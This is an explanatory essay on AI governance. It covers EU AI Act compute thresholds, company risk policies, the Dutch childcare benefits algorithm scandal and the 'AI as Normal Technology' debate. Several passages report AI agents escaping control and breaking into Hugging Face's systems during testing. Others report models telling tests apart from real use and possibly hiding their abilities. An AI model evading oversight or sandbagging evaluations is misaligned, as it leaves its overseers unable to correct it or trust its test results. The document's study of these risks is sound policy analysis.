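The rules about uses apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products, and others are used in one of eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026) discusses the same rules for lenders that use AI to assess customers' creditworthiness.

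The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not its capability. A small model that ranks CVs could be high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that plans holidays would not be. This makes sense because a weak system can do serious harm when officials or employers rely on it, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

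The rules about models apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers do with it. One product can fall under both these rules and the rules about uses. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a large model, the model's developer has duties because of what the model can do, and the software firm has duties because the tool is used for recruitment.

### What "systemic risk" means in the Act

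Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely, for example through the products that other companies build on the model. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase differently, for harm from the widespread use of AI.

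High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so the best models would meet it even if every model were harmless. A model that could help a novice make a virus might also stop meeting it once ten better models existed, even though the model would be no safer.

The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than many academics do. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, including environmental damage and discrimination. Ordinary models could cause both if enough people used them.

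The Act's introductory text, which Uuk and colleagues quote, is broader than the definition. It lists disinformation and bias along with weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. It also states that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and that misuse, autonomy and access to tools affect it. So the legal category starts from capability, but a regulator applying it also has to consider propensity and access.

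### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

It is hard to say exactly which models are the most advanced, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication).

The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

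Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which brings the total to six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

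6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is 80% above the threshold. The model would cross it after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training, but its developer could calculate this before training began. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that under the Act, developers are expected to know in advance, because training on this scale takes considerable planning.

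The formula has to be adjusted for the many models that use only part of their parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth of its parameters, the total would be 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the presumption wouldn't apply. But under *Recital 111*, the total also includes the computing power used to fine-tune a model and generate artificial training data for it.

Under the Act, developers can contest the presumption with evidence about what their model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. For example, the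 Commission might designate a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations if it could operate other people's computers unsupervised and had 50 million users.

### What developers then have to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from hackers.

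A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers who don't follow it have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the Code must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

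They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, they work out how the harm might happen, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that they have to consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

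According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model before releasing it. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code also exempts a model from its rules on theft and hacking if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption follows the same marginal-risk argument, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

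### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales. Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff, which is very few for a job that covers every major developer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

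The office sent its first formal questions in late August. It asked about security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and also sent questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly threatened a recall over specific incidents before.

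It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't cover testing itself, but argued that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

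Article 55 gives some support to the official's reading because it includes risks that arise from a model's development. If courts reject that reading, the Act will have little force over models that companies haven't released yet, even though testers sometimes switch off safeguards at that stage.

In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents will miss those a company's monitoring doesn't detect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI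 Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps by January, though officially it has only requested information.

### The companies' own thresholds

Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lot depends on their safety policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

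| Level | What the model could do | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High", for weapons | Help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI "Critical", for weapons | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Strong safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft |
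| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help expert teams make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 did | Protection against more expert and better-funded misuse |

Most of these definitions describe what someone could do with the model's help, so they are much closer to measuring uplift than a count of operations is. OpenAI's "High" level compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, it captures the total effect of several small increases, even if each looks harmless compared with the last. But uplift is much harder to measure than computing power. A laboratory trial can take over a year, so companies have to rely mostly on written tests and expert judgement.

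Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It dropped this promise in a policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop on their own, less careful ones will set the pace of development.

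That may well be true, but a threshold means less if the company can carry on after crossing it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both policies illustrate Carlsmith's point that competition can put careful companies at a disadvantage. A law that applied to every developer would reduce this pressure.

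### How two American states define catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophe by its results. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
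- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law close to California's.

Both states therefore set a much lower bar than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. Their laws cover only harm from a single incident, which excludes gradual disempowerment, however severe. They apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, so the model with 200 billion parameters would be above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

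### Is computing power a good trigger?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks it is a poor one. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama had 8 billion and was trained on 15 trillion. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and training Llama about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the better model needed about a fifth of the computing power.

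Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens quickly. If software efficiency triples in a year, a developer could match the model that took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk in December 2024. But large companies keep training bigger models, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore gradually catches models that are no longer among the most advanced and misses small ones with abilities that only the largest once had.

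Another problem is that models can improve after training. Bengio and colleagues report that these gains account for a growing part of AI progress. The Act counts fine-tuning before release, but not the computing power a model uses to reason about a question or the tools users later connect to it. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training computing power would, and that many cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

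According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies that fine-tune a model after its release take on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses about a third of the original training compute. For the model with 200 billion parameters, that would be 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far more than someone would need to remove its safeguards.

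Testing models directly can also miss abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in tests. If a developer contests the presumption, a model that hid its abilities would help the developer avoid the stricter rules. A developer's records of the chips it used, and for how long, don't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

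The same model can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on what it can access. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models rather than complete systems, but under its principle of "contextual risk assessment", developers should consider the software a model is likely to become part of. They can't foresee every setting, which is a good reason to have rules about uses as well. The EU has postponed those rules, so the Act currently does less about this problem than its text suggests.

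Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that computing power is still useful because developers can calculate it even before training a model, and outsiders can check the figure. They recommend it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer study. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on other evidence. It is acceptable for this filter to flag some harmless models, since the result is some unnecessary testing by companies that have already spent millions of dollars on training. The filter also spares universities and small firms that train much smaller models.

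The Act mostly follows this approach. Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the developer's own assessment then determines the safeguards. Hooker mainly suggested thresholds that change as the field does and combine computing power with other measures. The Commission can do both, but the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in July 2026. The greater danger is a small model that acquires a dangerous ability but stays below the threshold, because the Commission has to notice such a model before it can designate it.

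## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: serious harm from a weak system

The Dutch tax authority used a small statistical model in checking childcare benefits. The model only scored applications for the risk of errors, and no threshold based on computing power would have applied to it. But it was part of a process in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most of those accused came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website describes evictions, broken homes and financial ruin. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

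### How the model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran the model every month before paying out childcare and rent benefits. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), explains how the model worked.

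The model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The number they checked each month depended on how many staff were available, so there was no fixed score below which a family would avoid a check.

Employees had trained the model on thousands of applications that colleagues had already judged correct or incorrect. A childcare score rose, for example, if the parents paid only a small share of the cost or if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. Low-income families receive the highest benefits, so paying a small share would often have been a sign of poverty. The ministry found that applicants with the 1,000 highest childcare scores disproportionately lived in cities, had no partner, had a household income below €20,000 and had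 several children in care for long hours.

Staff had included nationality partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because they had noticed more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Nationality alone could never get an application selected, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicates how long they have been in the country, so removing the nationality question, as the tax authority did for childcare in October 2018, wouldn't by itself have stopped the model from treating immigrants differently. The data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

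### How much of the harm came from the model

Staff, not the model, decided whether a family was entitled to a benefit, and until the end of 2019 they applied the law very strictly. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the state paying €10,000 and the parents owing the other €2,000. If the parents paid €200 too little, staff could stop the benefit and demand the full €10,000 back.

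The best figures on the model's role come from the benefits agency's own study, Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected are officially recognised victims of the scandal.

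The number of victims depends on who is counted, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund article puts it at more than 20,000 families. Even by that count, the model selected at most about a quarter of them. Its influence may have been wider, though, because the tax authority also passed its scores to teams investigating abuse. The ministry admitted this in 2022, after telling parliament that the tax authority had not used the model in such investigations.

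The agency also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. It found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. In the childcare sample, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. The sampling method caused some of this similarity, because the researchers had drawn equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group. The people in the childcare comparison group were also ones the agency already considered high-risk because their benefits were large. The study therefore compares people who entered the same harsh process in different ways, and can't show what would have happened to them if nobody had selected them at all.

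Officials also broke their own rules. They were supposed to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but of 221 childcare applicants in the model's sample who hadn't fully answered a first letter, only 71 got a reminder. The strict law and the way officials applied it probably caused most of the harm, while the model helped determine which families officials looked at. Amnesty International, which strongly criticises the model, makes a similar judgement in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calling the model a small but important aspect of the scandal.

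### Little capability, great authority

Staff corrected 60 to 70% of the applications the model selected, but that figure partly measured how strict the staff were. They sometimes corrected a benefit because a document was missing, even if the agency itself had failed to record it properly. The tax authority then used the results of these checks to train the model further. If staff wrongly stopped a single mother's benefit over a lost letter, that decision could become another training example of an "incorrect" application from a single parent. Staff also checked some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

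A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias. It also found that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Nobody seems to have shown that the model could identify fraud, which is a different and harder task than identifying mistakes.

The harm didn't require bad intentions either. The tax authority said it aimed to catch errors early so that families wouldn't face large repayments later. The model also didn't need much access, because a high score delayed a payment and sent the application to someone who could stop the payment.

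Human review is a common safeguard against AI mistakes, but here families lost their money at the review stage. The reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so they could not tell that the model was picking the wrong people. Appeals could also have corrected mistakes, but there were only 3,700 objections to the nearly 93,000 applications the model selected, or about 4%. In the agency's childcare sample, 46 of the 67 objections from people the model had selected succeeded, which suggests that many decisions were wrong.

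A more capable model might not have helped. If it had been better at finding small errors, staff applying the same rules could have ruined even more families. Under more forgiving rules, the crude model would mostly have wasted people's time on paperwork, though it would still have discriminated. This supports the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that the power people give a system matters more than how capable it is.

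### Systems that do not work

The Dutch case is one of many in which public bodies relied on poor software. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that critics of AI often assume, as the people who sell it do, that it works. For example, a debate about whether a hiring program is fair may skip the question of whether it can identify good employees.

To show how often this assumption fails, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four groups:

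| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Researchers claimed to predict criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula based on data so poor that its developers had discarded two-thirds of the records |
| Failure after release | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
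| False or exaggerated claim | ScaleFactor sold AI accounting software, but human accountants did most of the work |

The closest parallel to the Dutch scandal is MIDAS, an algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people in Michigan for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid", and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results.

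The 283 examples show that a system can be useless, or nearly so, and still have serious consequences when an institution acts on its output. They can't show what share of AI systems don't work, because Raji and colleagues chose them for their failures. A product that doesn't work also presents no difficult trade-off, since it has no benefits to set against the harm. American regulators can already act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

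The Dutch model fits this argument only partly. It may have been fairly good at finding applications that staff would correct, and the harm came afterward, when the law turned small mistakes into large debts. Testing whether the model worked would have exposed its weak indicators and biased training data, but it wouldn't have changed that law.

Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", since a system has to work before it can work too well. That was reasonable in 2022, but it is much less convincing in late 2026, now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems during a test. The older problem remains, though, because benefits agencies and employers can keep using crude systems whatever the best models can do.

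### What gets studied

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go further and say that talk about future AI draws attention away from the people AI harms now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

How people frame the problem affects what they study. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping these subjects but keeping a section on unreliable systems. They said that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

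This division of labour is sensible if somebody does the other half. However, neither edition would have contained much about the Dutch model, because a program that only scores benefit applications isn't general-purpose AI.

Expert rankings also depend on what the experts count as serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method). "Dangerous capabilities" tied with two other risks for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail at their tasks, wasn't among the top five, so its mean was at most 3.44.

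The experts saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. They also saw a risk from weak systems, and put the chance that a lack of capability or robustness would cause a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% with those measures in place.

A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If 20,000 Dutch families had each lost €30,000, the total would be €600 million, far too little to qualify, so the ranking is a poor guide to which harms are already ruining people's lives. Experts also rated only the risks they had expertise in, so the figures for dangerous capabilities came from people who work on them. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated forecasts.

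### Does one concern crowd out the other?

People who concentrate on dangerous capabilities can reply that they are trying to prevent the largest and least reversible harms. The Dutch government could switch off its model, stop applying the law so strictly and pay compensation, which it has been doing since 2020. Compensation can't give families back the years they spent in debt, but human extinction couldn't be remedied at all. That is a good reason to spend money on preventing unlikely disasters, but it doesn't settle how much, because the harm to Dutch parents is certain and the probability of extinction is disputed.

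Some remedies can address both concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest liability, transparency requirements and mandatory insurance. These could make organisations more careful with weak and powerful systems. Independent testing could expose both a benefits model that discriminates and a chatbot that helps people make weapons. Other remedies address only one concern. Protecting a model from theft, for example, would not have helped the Dutch parents, who needed rules about how officials used the model.

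In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also studied public opinion directly, through three online experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated the different risks.

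The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about present harms. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

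This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, and it provides little evidence about funding or law. Participants can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but money a research fund spends on one is unavailable for the other, and a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

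Researchers could test this by checking whether grants and new laws on discrimination by algorithms became rarer as governments paid more attention to advanced AI. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses while enforcing those for powerful models, as the critics would predict, but the timing alone doesn't show why the EU did this.

Public bodies also neglected these harms before existential risk became a popular subject. The Netherlands' deputy ombudsman questioned the model's use of nationality in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT appeared, but the tax authority kept using it for childcare until 2018. In 2024 the data protection authority warned that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against people, and that "very little has changed" since the scandal (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*,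 2024).

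## "AI as Normal Technology"

The Dutch model mattered because of the authority people gave it, not because of what it could do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to all AI, however capable. In their view, even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet are normal, because they changed society gradually and people stayed in charge of them.

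### From capability to power

Like Victoria Krakovna, Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. Krakovna replaces it with "capability", but Narayanan and Kapoor add the concept of power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Carlsmith attributes much of human dominance to culture and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat AI as one more technology that adds to human power.

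Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They describe the usual fear as being that growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power. For example, a bank could let a very capable model recommend loans but not move money.

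This usefully corrects arguments that go straight from "AI can do more" to "AI will take over". But Carlsmith worries about systems that seek power nobody gave them, so a lot depends on how well the limits on their power work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those limits to work because organisations adopt technology slowly and have many ways to control it.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from the applications that companies build with them. Adoption comes later, when people use the applications and change how they work. Methods can improve very fast while applications and adoption lag.

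AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because crashes can cause serious harm, so developers could extend the practice only a little at a time. A sepsis-prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic shows what can go wrong. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

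A new technology can take longer to adopt than to invent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories didn't gain much from it until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they trained workers. Early use of generative AI also looked modest. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

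Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to AI's economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. It tests much less of lawyers' daily work, which is harder to grade.

### Control by ordinary engineering

If a person has to approve everything an AI system does, the system loses most of its value, or the person starts approving without looking. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that other industries already use. Auditors can examine a system before release, and monitors can alert a person when something unusual happens. A circuit breaker can halt a system that passes a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much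 as factory workers now oversee machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will often have good commercial reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper also gives social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to build more addictive feeds, and neither the market nor regulators did much about it because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular feed.

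Narayanan and Kapoor consider a machine that takes orders too literally, such as a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer to stories about a machine with no common sense, but it works less well for a system that behaves properly until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's insides and use other AI to catch it lying.

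"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Classifying a risk as speculative helps identify where research is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the risk smaller in the meantime. If astronomers had expected to learn the answer only a month before impact, a 2% chance would have been a good reason to prepare.

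In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that keeping control of AI without first giving it the right aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 challenges both claims, because the agents caused the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Better isolation and monitoring might well have stopped them, so the incident supports their advice about controls, but it also shows that a leading company can fail to apply those controls.

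### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the fraudster uses other software to pick the victim and use the stolen password. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model strict enough to prevent all misuse would refuse too much honest work, and that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model. For fraudulent email, these are spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they include checks on who orders dangerous materials.

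They therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. The know-how is already widespread, and as training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits. Limits could also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would expose all their users. Similarly, in the 2000s, computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

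Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to take a shock and recover from it. Many of the measures they list, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Others involve a trade-off. Open-weight models, for example, give more defenders access to good tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading such models would make a superintelligence harder to control if one were built.

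In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson took up the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI is normal at all. He accepted that its effects on jobs would be slow but thought its unexpected abilities might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

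The best historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, on the grounds that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have also been freely available for years, and defenders now use them routinely.

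These examples show that restrictions can be harmful and unnecessary, but not that defenders will always catch up in time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before security improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption also creates a problem for resilience. A hospital that wants better security has to find money, retrain staff and replace old systems, the same steps that make adoption slow. In their May 2026 essay, they concede that attackers don't have to do any of this. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and complain that the American government has done little to prepare them. So restrictions may be valuable even if they give defenders only a few more months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept modest measures of this kind, such as pre-release tests that give defenders time to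 prepare, as long as someone uses the time.

### AI against champion debaters

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in the essay. They said AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but that speed matters little in most real-world tasks.

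The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments that tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

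The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them favourable conditions. One group was the best performers from an online persuasion tournament of 1,154 people. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

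| Human persuaders | Average shift towards the proposal | How much further the AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
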